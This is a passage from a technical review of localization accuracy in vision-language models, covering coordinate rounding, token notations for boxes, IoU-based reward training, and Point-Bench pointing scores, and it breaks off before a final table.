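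| Image and scale | Lowest IoU, 50-pixel square | Average IoU, 50-pixel square | Smallest square that always stays at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 × 640, 1,000 steps | 0.97 | 0.99 | 25 pixels |
| 640 × 640, 100 steps | 0.76 | 0.88 | 253 pixels |
| 8,000 × 6,000, 1,000 steps | 0.74 | 0.87 | 277 pixels |

The averages assume that each edge is equally likely to fall anywhere between two steps and that rounding is the model's only error. Real models make other errors too, so their boxes are less accurate.

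When a model writes coordinates between 0 and 1, the number of decimals sets the number of steps, with 100 for two decimals and 1,000 for three. In a 640-pixel image, 1,000 steps are finer than whole pixels. Rounding to whole pixels allows an error of up to 0.5 pixels, which can lower the IoU to 0.96 on the 50-pixel object.

### Why rounding doesn't explain the RefCOCO scores

Chen and colleagues measured the smallest RefCOCO target at 105 pixels across. If it is square, rounding to 1,000 steps leaves its IoU at 0.988 or higher. Rounding can move a box across the threshold if it was already close, but it can't explain why more than half of all boxes fail.

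Zhu and colleagues tested this sensitivity by moving every coordinate of the labelled boxes by one step on a 1,000-step scale. IoU fell by 2.0% for targets that cover less than 5% of the image and by 0.9% for those that cover more than 10%. Rounding to the nearest step moves an edge by at most half a step, so if rounding were the only error, nearly all the small targets would pass at an IoU threshold of 0.95, but only 1.3% do. A shift of three steps, about 2 pixels in a photograph 640 pixels wide, lowered IoU by 6.1% for small targets, enough to fail at that threshold.

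Their training experiments support the same conclusion. One version of the model started with 30,000 RefCOCO examples and another with 80,000, then both had the same kind of reward-based training. They scored 93.0 and 93.1 at IoU 0.5, but at 0.95 the first scored 6.5 and the second 33.4. Both write coordinates on the same 1,000-step scale and find the target about equally often, so the gap at 0.95 must come from how precisely each learned to place the box's edges.

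Rounding matters more when the steps are large relative to the target. In a drone photograph of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels, rounding to a 1,000-step scale could lower the IoU of a box around a 20-pixel car by up to 19%. Even there, removing the rounding might not help much, since Grounding DINO doesn't round coordinates this way and still scores only about 4 on VisDrone at an IoU threshold of 0.95.

### Very large images

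*FindIt* includes a test with much larger images. In HR-InsDet, the model must find a particular object, given a picture of it, in a scene of about 8,000 by 6,000 pixels. The task therefore tests both locating a target at high resolution and recognizing it from a reference picture. RoboTools, another dataset in the benchmark, also uses a reference picture but takes its scenes from videos of robots handling tools. Its results give a rough idea of how well each model matches an object to its reference picture.

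| Model | RefCOCO average | RoboTools | HR-InsDet, easy | HR-InsDet, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 84.3 | 74.8 | 64.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5 | 27.3 | 48.4 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 87.3 | 52.6 | 17.1 | 13.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7 | 32.3 | 17.2 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.5 | 47.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

All the scores are F1 at IoU 0.5. Rounding alone could push a square target's IoU below 0.5 only if the target were less than 24 pixels wide, which is tiny for a scene of this size. *FindIt* also treats the coordinates of GLM-4.6V-Flash, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B as positions on a normalized grid, yet their scores on the easy set range from 64.1 to 0, so something other than the grid must explain the difference.

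InternVL3-8B also fails on RoboTools, so the cause is probably the matching. GPT-5.4, by contrast, finds nearly half of the targets on RoboTools but almost none on HR-InsDet, where its mean IoU is only 1.9 on the easy set. Its coordinates are in pixels, so the normalized scale doesn't apply. Either it loses too much detail when the image is shrunk, or the evaluation uses the wrong size for the shrunken image and misplaces every box. The published scores aren't enough to determine which. Qwen3.5-9B scores higher on HR-InsDet than on RoboTools, which also shows that RoboTools is an imperfect control. The two sets differ in more than resolution, and RoboTools has only 161 queries.

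A test of rounding on these images would need scores at an IoU threshold of 0.95, which *FindIt* doesn't report. In theory, rounding alone could lower the IoU below 0.95 for any target less than about 277 pixels wide. Cropping the image first would reduce the rounding error. In a crop 1,000 pixels wide and high, each of 1,000 steps covers one pixel, and the lowest IoU for the 50-pixel object rises from 0.74 to 0.96.

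### Resizing and patches

Resizing can reduce box accuracy more than rounding does because it removes detail before the model processes the image. When OpenAI's models shrink an 8,000 by 6,000 pixel image to fit a 2,048-pixel square, a 50-pixel object becomes about 13 pixels wide. To reach an IoU of 0.95, the model would have to place each edge within 0.16 pixels of its true position in the shrunken image.

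This problem rarely affects COCO photographs. Zhu and colleagues limited input images to 409,600 pixels during reward-based training, and a 640 by 480 photograph has only 307,200. Under the same limit, the 8,000 by 6,000 scene would shrink by a factor of about 11 in each dimension, leaving the 50-pixel object less than 5 pixels wide.

The vision encoder's patches add another limit. A 50-pixel object spans between three and four 14-pixel patches in each direction, but fewer than two 32-pixel patches. Some models then merge neighbouring patches. *GroundAnything* combines each two-by-two block into one vector, which would cover 28 by 28 pixels if the patches were 14 pixels wide.

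A model can place edges precisely even when patches are large, because the vector for a patch can also carry information about where an edge crosses it. The strict scores show that models use this information. A square target 250 pixels wide passes at 0.95 only if the box's edges are within about 3 pixels on average, which is far less than the width of a patch. Hi-R1 passes at 0.95 for 39% of its large targets. Small or shrunken objects are harder, because few patches contain any of the object and each also covers a lot of background.

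It is still unclear how much patch size contributes. *GroundAnything* tried several vision encoders and found that MoonViT-V2 worked best, but encoders also differ in training and design. To measure its effect, an experiment would have to change only the patch size and compare scores at 0.95 for targets of different sizes.

### How well people agree on edges

The label is one person's judgement of where the object ends. An IoU of 0.95 on a 50-pixel square allows about 0.6 pixels of error at each edge. Fur, shadows, motion blur and partly hidden legs can easily make two careful people differ by more than that.

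None of the results at 0.95 described here includes a human score. The nearest evidence is the robot-skills benchmark by Qi and colleagues, in which volunteers drew boxes around general objects with a mean IoU of 0.83. For a square object, 0.83 corresponds to each edge being off by 4.4% of the object's width, or 2.2 pixels if the object is 50 pixels wide. That is more than three times the margin at 0.95. But some of the volunteers' boxes may have been on the wrong object. If that happened as often as they missed when pointing (4.5% of the time), their other boxes averaged about 0.87. The volunteers may also have worked faster than professional annotators, so 0.83 isn't a ceiling for COCO.

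Comparing datasets gives indirect evidence that the labels matter. Wang and colleagues also tested models on HumanRef, a set of referring expressions about people. Qwen3-VL-8B scores 78.6 there at IoU 0.5 and 55.7 at IoU 0.95, so it keeps 71% of its score. On the RefCOCOg validation set, its score falls from 88.6 to 33.4, so it keeps 38%. Nine of the ten systems they tested on both sets, including Grounding DINO, keep a larger share on HumanRef. Each model uses the same coordinate scale on both sets, so the difference must come from the images and labels. Either more consistent labels or larger targets in HumanRef would produce this difference.

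COCO shows a similar pattern. In *GroundAnything*, Qwen3-VL-8B is 12 points behind GPT-6 Astra at IoU 0.5 (67.5 and 79.8) but less than 2 points behind at 0.95 (24.5 and 26.1). Grounding DINO scores 26.3 at 0.95, and no system exceeds 28.6. These systems have very different designs but similar scores at 0.95, so a shared obstacle, such as small objects or inconsistent labels, is plausibly limiting them all.

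The paper's own results on RefCOCOg are far above that level. Its model that fills in coordinates in parallel scores 92.7 at IoU 0.5 and 88.6 at 0.95 on the validation set, so 96% of the boxes that are correct at 0.5 are also correct at 0.95. On COCO detection, the same model scores 75.3 and 22.4, which lowers that share to 30%. Targets in COCO detection are often smaller, which explains part of the gap, since Qwen3.7-Max's share also falls, from 53% to 31%. DeepSeek-VL2-27B similarly scores 74.4 at 0.95 on RefCOCO but 17.7 on COCO.

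*GroundAnything* attributes its RefCOCOg result to precise localization from language. It is at least as plausible that the model had already seen the same boxes in training, because both datasets take their boxes from COCO's annotations and a general ability to draw tight boxes should carry over better. The paper says its model was not trained on COCO detection but does not say whether it was trained on the RefCOCO sets. Testing these models on new photographs, each with boxes from two independent annotators, would show whether the tight fit carries over and how often one person's box matches another's with an IoU of at least 0.95.

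## How coordinates are written as tokens

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. A token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, such as a word, part of a word or a digit, so the model writes a box as a short series of tokens. Rounding coordinates to 1,000 steps accounts for little of the error on photographs like RefCOCO's, but two notations with the same 1,000 steps can differ in how easily a model learns to use them.

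### One box in several notations

The example target spans (400, 300) to (600, 400) in a photograph of 640 by 480 pixels. Its coordinates are 625, 625, 938 and 833 on a scale from 0 to 1000. The table compares ways of writing such a box. It leaves out opening and closing tags except for LocateAnything, where they are part of the design.

| Notation | Tokens for one box | New vocabulary entries | Step across 640 pixels |
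|---|---|---|---|
| Text coordinates | 12 digits, plus brackets and commas | None | 0.64 pixels |
| One location token per value | 4 | About 1,000 | 0.64 pixels |
| Hi-Token | 12 | 60 | 0.64 pixels |
| GETok, grid tokens only | 2 | 1,024 | 20 pixels |
| GETok, grid and offset tokens | 4 | 1,034 | 10 pixels |
| LocateAnything | 6, in one pass | About 1,000 | 0.64 pixels |
| MolmoPoint | 3 for a point (no boxes) | 3 | About 4.7 pixels |

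Coordinates written as text use digits already in the model's vocabulary. The tokenizer that Zhu and colleagues use splits 625 into the tokens 6, 2 and 5, so a box with four three-digit coordinates takes 12 digit tokens and at least five more for brackets and commas. The same token 6 can stand for hundreds, tens or ones in either a horizontal or a vertical position, and the model has to infer which from the token's place in the sequence.

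Each location token represents a whole coordinate value, so a box takes only four tokens. This requires about 1,000 new vocabulary entries, and the vocabulary doesn't encode that the tokens for 625 and 626 represent neighbouring values.

Zhu and colleagues' proposed notation, Hi-Token, uses digits again but labels each one with its axis and decimal place. The horizontal position 625 becomes "x, hundreds, 6", then "x, tens, 2", then "x, ones, 5". The first token narrows the position to a tenth of the image's width, the second to a hundredth and the third to a thousandth. Two axes, three places and ten digits give 60 token types. The vertical position 625 uses three other tokens.

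GETok replaces pairs of numbers with tokens for places in the image. In *Grounding Everything in Tokens for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2025) lay a grid of 32 by 32 cells over the image and give each cell a token. In the example photograph, a cell measures 20 by 15 pixels. Two grid tokens mark opposite corners of a box. The model can then write an offset token for each corner, which keeps it in place, moves it one step in any of eight directions or deletes it. One step is 1/64 of the image's width or height, or half a cell, in the algorithm for building the training data in the paper's supplement. The ten offset tokens therefore double the grid's resolution. Doubling it with grid tokens alone would take 3,072 more of them.

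Even with offsets, GETok's steps are more than 15 times coarser than those of a 1,000-step scale. For a target of 200 by 100 pixels in this photograph, rounding alone can lower the IoU to 0.77 with grid tokens and 0.88 with offsets. GETok may still find objects of this size well, but it can't consistently draw tight boxes around them.

LocateAnything, from Wang and colleagues, keeps the location tokens but changes how the model produces them. The model writes its answer in blocks of six positions. A box block holds an opening tag, four coordinates and a closing tag, which the model predicts together in a single pass. Other blocks hold the object's name, mark the end of the answer or record that the object is absent. The model is trained on each answer both as an ordinary sequence and as blocks in which it sees only the first token and has to predict the rest together.

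One-pass decoding can fail when similar objects are in a row, because the model may output a coordinate halfway between two of them. In its default mode, LocateAnything therefore goes back to writing one token at a time for any block with broken syntax or an uncertain coordinate. A coordinate counts as uncertain if its most likely value has a probability below 0.7 and its five most likely values span more than 80 steps.

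Clark, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoPoint Better Pointing for VLMs with Grounding Tokens*, avoid written coordinates altogether. Their model points by selecting a piece of the image. It first writes a "patch" token, and a small added layer turns that token's internal state into a vector *q*. Another layer turns each image token, which covers 28 by 28 pixels, into a vector *k* of the same length, 512. The score of image token *i* is

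$$s_i = \frac{q \cdot k_i}{\sqrt{512}}$$

and the model selects the image token with the highest score. A second token chooses one of the four 14-by-14-pixel subpatches inside it in a similar way, and a third chooses one of nine positions in that subpatch. Neighbouring positions are 14/3, or about 4.7, pixels apart at any image size. Each point takes three tokens, compared with eight (six digits and two spaces) in the text format of Molmo2, the model's predecessor.

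A 1,000-step scale has steps smaller than 4.7 pixels unless the image is wider than about 4,700 pixels, so MolmoPoint gains no precision on ordinary photographs. It also produces only points. Marking box corners this way would probably be harder, because a corner often lies on background, where there is no part of the object to select.

### Why a near miss costs as much as a wild one

In ordinary training, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the loss depends only on the probability *p* of the correct one:

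$$L = -\log p$$

Suppose the correct answer is 323 and a model with location tokens gives it a probability of 0.6. The loss is 0.51 whether the remaining 0.4 goes to 324 or to 900. In a photograph 640 pixels wide, 324 would put the edge less than a pixel from its true position, while 900 would put it 369 pixels away.

Writing coordinates as digits helps less than it seems to, even though close values such as 323 and 324 often share digits. Training scores each digit on the assumption that the earlier ones are correct, and it gives every digit the same weight. If the correct value is 323, a probability of 0.4 on 9 as the first digit therefore adds as much loss as 0.4 on 4 as the last. Close values can also have entirely different digits, as 299 and 300 do. Zhu and colleagues tested whether boundaries like this one cause errors. Their model reached an IoU of 0.95 on 30.8% of targets with coordinates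 near a multiple of 100, compared with 33.2% of targets away from any boundary. Some of the targets near a multiple of 100 also lie at the edge of the image, which may explain part of the small drop.

Several teams have tried to make the loss depend on how far a predicted coordinate is from the correct one. Label smoothing, for example, gives partial credit for values near the correct one. *ExpVG* tested three versions of label smoothing on RefCOCO and its related datasets, and the ordinary loss ranked best on average for both decimals and integers. One version, which was stricter about the first digit than the last digit, lowered accuracy with integers from 79.4% to 73.5% on the RefCOCO validation set.

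Zhang, Xu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Phi-Ground Tech Report* (2025) with Microsoft's models for clicking on screens. They found that label smoothing might help with a small dataset and small training batches, but made no difference with millions of examples and batches of 2,048. Giving the hundreds digit more weight than the ones digit also stopped helping at that scale.

One reason may be that models learn the order of the numbers anyway. *ExpVG* measured how similar a model's internal representations of different coordinates were, and compared the similarity ranking with the true numerical order. The correlation was 0.64 after ordinary training and 0.47 after training with label smoothing, where 1 is a perfect match. The ordinary loss never rewards a close but wrong answer within a single example, but similar images have labels that differ by a few pixels, so a model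 that sees enough of them probably learns to spread its probability over neighbouring values.

### Experiments that favour ordinary numbers

*ExpVG* fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5, an older VLM with 7 billion parameters, on 112,370 grounding conversations and changed one design choice at a time. Writing coordinates as integers from 0 to 100 scored higher than writing them as two-place decimals on all nine evaluation splits, by 0.2 to 1.5 points at IoU 0.5. Both notations have 100 steps, so the difference isn't due to rounding.

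In *ExpVG*, integers beat location tokens by a clear margin. Its location tokens were ten new digit words, with two used for each coordinate, rather than the usual separate token for each value. This makes the notation closer to Hi-Token's with the axis and place labels removed. Designs that computed the box from the model's internal state instead of writing it out did worse than all the written formats.

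According to the paper, integers work well because the language model already uses them for coordinates. When the researchers gave Vicuna, the language model inside LLaVA-1.5, a grounding question without an image, it answered with integer coordinates.

Normalized coordinates also beat pixels in every format that *ExpVG* tested. Each number appears more often in training when coordinates are normalized, because the same values recur in images of any size. Pixel values spread over a wider range that includes many rare numbers. This result comes from one older model with a fixed input size of 336 pixels, so it may not apply to a model like Qwen2.5-VL, which processes images at close to their original size.

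Zhang and colleagues tried dividing each axis of the screen into 1,000 intervals with a special token for each. They initialized and trained the new tokens in several ways, but the models performed poorly and sometimes collapsed. For the final models, the team kept coordinates as ordinary text on a scale of 1,000. The report's introduction lists location tokens among the techniques that stop mattering in large-scale training. Both descriptions support using ordinary text, but the one in the introduction implies that the new tokens fail to help, not that they do harm.

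### Experiments that favour new tokens

Zhu and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL on 80,000 RefCOCO examples, once with Hi-Token and once with a location token for each value, keeping the other settings the same. At IoU 0.5, Hi-Token scored 79.0 and the location tokens scored 64.1. At IoU 0.95, the scores were 31.7 and 23.0.

Identical training settings can favour one notation, so the researchers also tuned the learning rate, training schedule and initialization for the location tokens. This raised the location tokens' scores to 74.0 and 26.3. Hi-Token, without such tuning, still led by 5.4 points at IoU 0.95.

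Finding more targets accounts for 1.8 points of Hi-Token's 5.4-point lead at IoU 0.95, and tighter boxes account for the other 3.6. This split is based on the tuned location-token model, which drew a box with an IoU of at least 0.95 for 36% of the targets it located at IoU 0.5. With the same share, Hi-Token would have scored 28.1 at 0.95, 1.8 points more than the location-token model.

The experiment didn't include a model trained on the same 80,000 examples with ordinary digits. The original Qwen2.5-VL writes ordinary digits, but it wasn't trained on those examples, and the paper reports conflicting scores for it. The results therefore show that Hi-Token is better than 1,000 separate tokens when data is limited, but not that labelling digits by axis and place is better than using the digits the model already has. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't separated the effects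 of the smaller vocabulary, the coarse-to-fine order and the separate axes.

Wang and colleagues did include ordinary text. They trained models only on COCO, where a photograph can contain many objects, and averaged F1 over several IoU thresholds:

| Training and decoding | Mean F1 | Boxes per second |
|---|---|---|
| Text coordinates | 49.1 | 1.3 |
| Location tokens | 50.1 | 3.9 |
| Box blocks, decoded token by token | 52.1 | 3.9 |
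| Box blocks, decoded in one pass | 49.6 | 16.9 |
| Box blocks, default mode | 51.6 | 13.2 |

Location tokens are one point more accurate than text and three times as fast. Training on whole boxes adds another two points when the model still writes the tokens one by one. This gain must come from training, because the output is the same as with ordinary location tokens. Decoding each box in one pass is about four times as fast but lowers accuracy by 2.5 points. The default mode recovers most of that loss.

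With a stronger starting model, the notation makes even less difference. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same RefCOCO-family data with text coordinates, location tokens and grid tokens, and measured accuracy at IoU 0.5:

| Notation | RefCOCO testA | RefCOCO+ testA | RefCOCOg test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text coordinates | 92.9 | 89.9 | 87.4 |
| Location tokens | 92.3 | 89.9 | 87.1 |
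| Grid tokens | 93.0 | 90.6 | 87.6 |

Grid tokens score only 0.1 to 0.7 points higher than text coordinates, though the paper describes this as a clear advantage. A score near 93 on RefCOCO testA has a sampling margin of about 0.7 points either way, so a 0.1-point difference there is meaningless.

The full GETok system shows larger gains. Its average accuracy over eight splits is 88.2 at IoU 0.5 and 72.8 at IoU 0.8, compared with 86.6 and 70.9 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores slightly lower than the text-coordinate model in the table above, so it apparently did not get the extra training. The gains therefore come from both the new tokens and the new data.

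The same problem affects the segmentation scores. GETok raises Qwen2.5-VL-7B's gIoU on ReasonSeg from 51.5 to 55.8 on the test set and from 55.4 to 59.2 on the validation set. To produce a mask, GETok writes about nine grid tokens and passes their positions to SAM. To create the training labels, the researchers ran SAM on every grid point and kept adding the resulting masks as long as each addition brought the combined mask closer to the human label. Several well-placed points can describe a complex shape better than one box, so this gain is weak evidence about how to write boxes.

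The largest gain over text coordinates is in pointing at small elements on a screen, which ScreenSpot-Pro tests with screenshots of professional software. After training on the same synthetic screenshots, MolmoPoint's screen model scored 60.2, and a version of Molmo2 that writes text coordinates scored 52.3. Without that training, the general MolmoPoint and Molmo2 models scored 36.4 and 30.4. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because MolmoPoint's earlier training used a larger batch, a slightly different data mixture and new tracking data.

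This gain more likely comes from MolmoPoint not having to learn how image content maps to numbers than from finer steps. When Clark and colleagues gave the models more image crops than in training, the screen version of MolmoPoint improved slightly, to 61.1, while models with text coordinates fell below 10. Finer steps probably don't explain the gain because the rounding error is already small compared with the targets. According to Zhang and colleagues, the average target on ScreenSpot-Pro covers 0.07% of the screen. On a screen of 3,840 by 2,160 pixels, this is the area of a square about 76 pixels wide, and rounding to 1,000 steps moves a point by less than 2 pixels along each axis.

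### Why the results conflict

No experiment varies training data, initialization, model size and task one at a time, so any explanation of the conflict is partly inference.

The amount of training data per token is consistent with many of the results. Zhu and colleagues used 80,000 examples, in which each of the 1,000 location tokens occurs 320 times on average and 985 of them occur fewer than 1,000 times, while each Hi-Token entry occurs 16,000 times on average. Models with far more data do well with location tokens. Rex-Omni, which uses the same kind of location token, had 22 million training samples of various kinds and reached 31.1 at IoU 0.95 on RefCOCO, about the same as Hi-Token after supervised training. LocateAnything had 785 million labelled boxes, enough for more than 3 million uses of each location token on average.

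GETok's grid size shows the same trade-off. Increasing the grid from 16 to 32 cells per side raised accuracy at IoU 0.8 from 68.9 to 70.9. Increasing it to 64 halved the rounding error again but raised accuracy only to 71.2. The larger grid has 4,096 tokens, so each gets about a quarter as much training as in the 32-by-32 grid. Adding ten offset tokens to the 32-by-32 grid instead raised accuracy to 72.6.

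Too little data per token can't explain the result in *ExpVG*, however. It added only ten new digit words, so even with a single box per conversation, each would have occurred about 90,000 times on average. They still did clearly worse than the existing digits. Initialization is a better explanation. The language model has already learned about numbers, including their order, through ordinary digits, while new tokens have to acquire this from the grounding data. Zhu and colleagues raised the accuracy of location tokens at IoU 0.5 by almost 10 points with tuning that included initialization, but Zhang and colleagues tried several initializations without success.

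MolmoPoint also starts with untrained parts. With very few pointing examples, it did worse than a model with text coordinates, but with only 8,192 examples it was about 20 points ahead. Its new parts are probably easier to train than 1,000 arbitrary location tokens because the image tokens it selects already represent what is in each part of the picture.

Model size may matter too. Hi-Token's lead over untuned location tokens at IoU 0.95 was 9.0 points with Qwen3-VL-2B but only 2.6 with Qwen3-VL-4B, mostly because the location tokens' score rose from 18.8 to 29.6. Larger models may need fewer examples to learn rare tokens. The trend is uncertain because only two sizes from this family were tested, and the location tokens had no extra tuning in either. Still, results from a 3-billion-parameter model may not hold for much larger ones.

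The task affects how much a short notation helps. Ren and colleagues calculate that if each token independently has a 98% chance of being correct, a 12-token box is valid 78% of the time and three such boxes only 48%. The 98% figure is an assumption. In *FindIt*, most models followed the requested format in well over 90% of their answers, so syntax errors reduce accuracy little when the answer is a single box. They could reduce it more in a scene with 100 objects. Wang and colleagues tested on images with many objects, which may be why location tokens outperformed text in their tests but not in the comparison by Ren and colleagues.

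### Training with rewards based on overlap

Reinforcement learning can avoid the loss that treats 324 and 900 alike. The model writes complete boxes, a program scores each one by its IoU with the label, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A box that is one step off gets almost full reward, while a box on the other side of the image gets none.

Zhu and colleagues use a common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model generates 16 answers to each question. Each answer's score is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of the group's rewards. Training raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards and lowers it for the rest.

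They started from the Hi-Token model after supervised training and compared several rewards on RefCOCO:

| Training | Mean IoU | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 72.4 | 79.0 | 31.7 |
| Overlap reward | 76.1 | 89.0 | 30.3 |
| Full reward without the gate | 80.4 | 91.9 | 31.3 |
| Full reward | 84.3 | 93.1 | 33.4 |

The overlap reward raised accuracy at IoU 0.5 by 10 points but left accuracy at 0.95 at about 30%. The share of boxes passing at 0.5 that also passed at 0.95 fell from 40% to 34%. Some of this fall may be harmless, since the newly located targets were probably harder and had less distinct edges.

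Raw IoU gives only a weak incentive to tighten a box that already fits well. Improving the IoU from 0.93 to 0.96 adds 0.03 to the reward, while moving the box from the wrong zebra to the right one can add 0.9. If a group of 16 answers includes both zebras, the choice of zebra affects their relative rewards far more than how tightly each box fits. This explanation is incomplete, because when all 16 boxes are on the right object, dividing by the spread of the rewards enlarges small differences.

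The full reward gives far more weight to tight boxes. It scores whether each coordinate is within 50, 10 and 3 steps of the label, and it adds bonuses when IoU reaches 0.5, 0.9 and 0.95. The bonus for reaching 0.95 is worth 4 points after weighting, while the IoU term is worth at most 1. A gate withholds the coordinate scores and bonuses from boxes with almost no overlap, which could otherwise get credit when one edge happens to line up. Without the gate, accuracy at IoU 0.95 falls from 33.4 to 31.3.

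Even with this strong incentive, accuracy at an IoU threshold of 0.95 was only 1.7 points higher than after supervised training. Most of the improvement came from boxes that had missed badly. The share of boxes with an IoU below 0.5 fell from 20.6% to 7.1%, and the share between 0.7 and 0.95 grew by most of that difference.

The version that began with 30,000 examples instead of 80,000 shows the same limit more clearly. The full reward raised its accuracy by about 15 points at IoU 0.5 but by only about 1 point at 0.95. Reinforcement learning apparently did little to teach precise edges if supervised training hadn't already done so. The gap between the two versions at 0.95 is surprisingly large, though, and the number of examples may not be the only cause.

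In the experiments by Ren and colleagues, the reward for boxes combines IoU with the distance between corners, and a second stage rewards offset tokens that improve the first answer. On the six splits that have both scores, the supervised model averages 89.8 at IoU 0.5 and 74.9 at IoU 0.8, while the reinforcement-learning model averages 90.3 and 76.1. The two models had different training data, so the rewards may not account for the whole improvement. The small gain at 0.5 makes sense because a model already near 90 has fewer badly misplaced boxes to correct.

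### How much of the box error depends on the notation

For each experiment, the table lists how far the score falls short of 100 before and after a change of notation or block training, and what share of that shortfall the change removes. The experiments use different measures, so the values in the last column can be compared only roughly.

| Change | Measure | Shortfall before | Shortfall after | Share removed |
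|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals to integers (*ExpVG*) | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, RefCOCO validation | 21.4 | 20.6 | 4% |
| Text to location tokens (Wang and colleagues) | Mean F1, COCO | 50.9 | 49.9 | 2% |
| Location tokens to box-block training (Wang and colleagues) | Mean F1, COCO | 49.9 | 47.9 | 4% |
| Text to grid tokens (Ren and colleagues) | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, RefCOCO+ testA | 10.1 | 9.4 | 7% |
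| Tuned location tokens to Hi-Token (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy at IoU 0.5, RefCOCO | 26.0 | 21.0 | 19% |
| Tuned location tokens to Hi-Token (Zhu and colleagues) | Accuracy at IoU 0.95, RefCOCO | 73.7 | 68.3 | 7% |

Most of these changes remove less than a tenth of the error. The exception is Hi-Token, which removes 19% at IoU 0.5 compared with adding 1,000 new tokens that each get little training data. Writing coordinates as ordinary digits also avoids that shortage of data.

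More training had a larger effect in both papers that report it. When *ExpVG* repeated its grounding data to make training about six times as long, accuracy on the RefCOCO validation set rose from 79.4% to 85.2%, which removed 28% of the errors. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, increasing the number of training examples from 30,000 to 80,000 also removed 28% of the misses at IoU 0.95, if the two runs are otherwise comparable.

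Models that write coordinates as ordinary text can also draw tight boxes. In tests by Wang and colleagues on the RefCOCOg validation set, DeepSeek-VL2-Small has the highest score at IoU 0.95, with 45.6, compared with 41.5 for LocateAnything and 35.3 for Rex-Omni. On HumanRef, it scores the lowest of the three, with 46.5, compared with 68.8 for LocateAnything and 65.4 for Rex-Omni. The models differ in training data and much else, but this change in ranking is hard to explain if the notation sets a fixed limit on accuracy.

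The choice between well-trained notations therefore probably accounts for less than a tenth of box errors on these photographs. This estimate is least certain at IoU 0.95, because only Zhu and colleagues compare notations there, and they didn't train a model with ordinary digits on the same examples. Hi-Token's labels for axis and place would add nothing to strict accuracy if such a model also scored about 32, but about 5 points if it scored closer to 26.

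## Pointing accuracy on photographs and screens

A point has no edges, so pointing scores leave out the boundary errors that lower box scores at strict thresholds. They mostly measure whether a model found the right thing and, if there are several, whether it marked each one once. Precise placement matters more on a computer screen, where a target may be a tiny icon.

### How Point-Bench works

Point-Bench, the dataset in *PointArena*, has 982 queries about images, divided almost evenly into five categories.

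| Category | What the query asks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | The part of an object that someone would use | "Point to the handle used for pouring" |
| Spatial | An object identified by its position | "Point to the leftmost tree in the image" |
| Reasoning | Something the model has to work out from the scene | "Point to the tallest man-made object in the image" |
| Steerable | A target relative to a point already marked on the image | "Point to the item closest to the marked point" |
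| Counting | Every object that fits a description | "Point to all the blue cars in the image" |

To make the queries hard, annotators tried each one on three anonymous models and kept it only if at most one model answered correctly. A score of 70% therefore doesn't mean that a model fails on three in ten ordinary requests.

To label a target, annotators clicked on it, used SAM to draw a mask and corrected the result. Other annotators then checked the masks. Some outlines are still coarse, according to the paper, so a few points near an edge may be scored incorrectly.

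A point is correct if it falls inside the target's mask. In every category except counting, the prompt asks for one point, and the program scores only the first point in the reply. Counting queries follow the all-or-nothing rule described earlier. If a model pointed to each car correctly 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass a query with ten cars only 74% of the time.

### Scores by category

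Most of the scores below come from a March 2026 comparison by Clark and colleagues, who took many of them from the Point-Bench leaderboard. The two Qwen3.5-4B rows are from *PointRL*, published in August.

| | Average | Affordance | Spatial | Reasoning | Counting | Steerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 89.1 | 92.3 | 83.6 | 87.8 | 95.6 | 86.3 |
| MolmoPoint-8B | 70.7 | 85.9 | 76.9 | 77.2 | 74.5 | 39.0 |
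| Molmo2-8B | 68.7 | 84.8 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.4 | 44.5 |
| Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5 | 67.1 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 68.5 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B with PointRL | 65.6 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 70.5 | 60.7 | 50.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 | 59.2 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 58.5 | 81.3 | 65.6 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 56.1 | 65.7 | 69.2 | 58.6 | 47.5 | 40.0 |

With 982 queries, a score near 70 has a sampling margin of almost 3 points either way, so MolmoPoint-8B's 2-point lead over Molmo2-8B could be due to chance. The gap between MolmoPoint-8B and people is much larger, at 18 points. Steerable queries account for about half of that gap and counting for almost a quarter.

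On affordance and spatial queries, MolmoPoint-8B is only 6 or 7 points below the human score. People miss about 16% of the spatial targets, which suggests that some queries are ambiguous or some masks are wrong, so the best models may have little left to gain on these queries.

To answer a steerable query, the model has to find the mark, decide what it is on, and then find something else in relation to it. One query in *PointRL* is for the face of the person that the mark is on. If the mark is on the person's sleeve, the model must take it to mean the whole person and then find the face. The paper also describes a shortcut in which the model places its answer close to the mark instead of on the target.

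Gemini-Robotics-ER-1.5 scores 67.5 on steerable queries, far above any other model in the table, although it is behind MolmoPoint-8B in the other four categories. Google built it for robots, which often have to act relative to a current position, and this may explain the difference. If MolmoPoint-8B did as well on steerable queries, its average would rise to about 76. The Molmo models do badly on these queries even though the images come from PixMo, the data collection behind those models, so familiar images apparently don't solve the problem.

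### Later results

The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (May 2026) reports 44.0 on steerable queries and 53.1 on counting, so that model has the same weaknesses. *WeVisOne-VL* (October 2026) reports 71.9 for its 4-billion-parameter model, but this is an F1 score, which gives partial credit on counting queries and penalizes extra points that the official program ignores. The 71.9 therefore can't be ranked against MolmoPoint-8B's 70.7 or counted as a new record.

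There appear to be no public Point-Bench scores for the large closed models of autumn 2026. *GroundingPI* does test GPT-6 Astra on pointing, using photographs from other datasets. The table gives F1:

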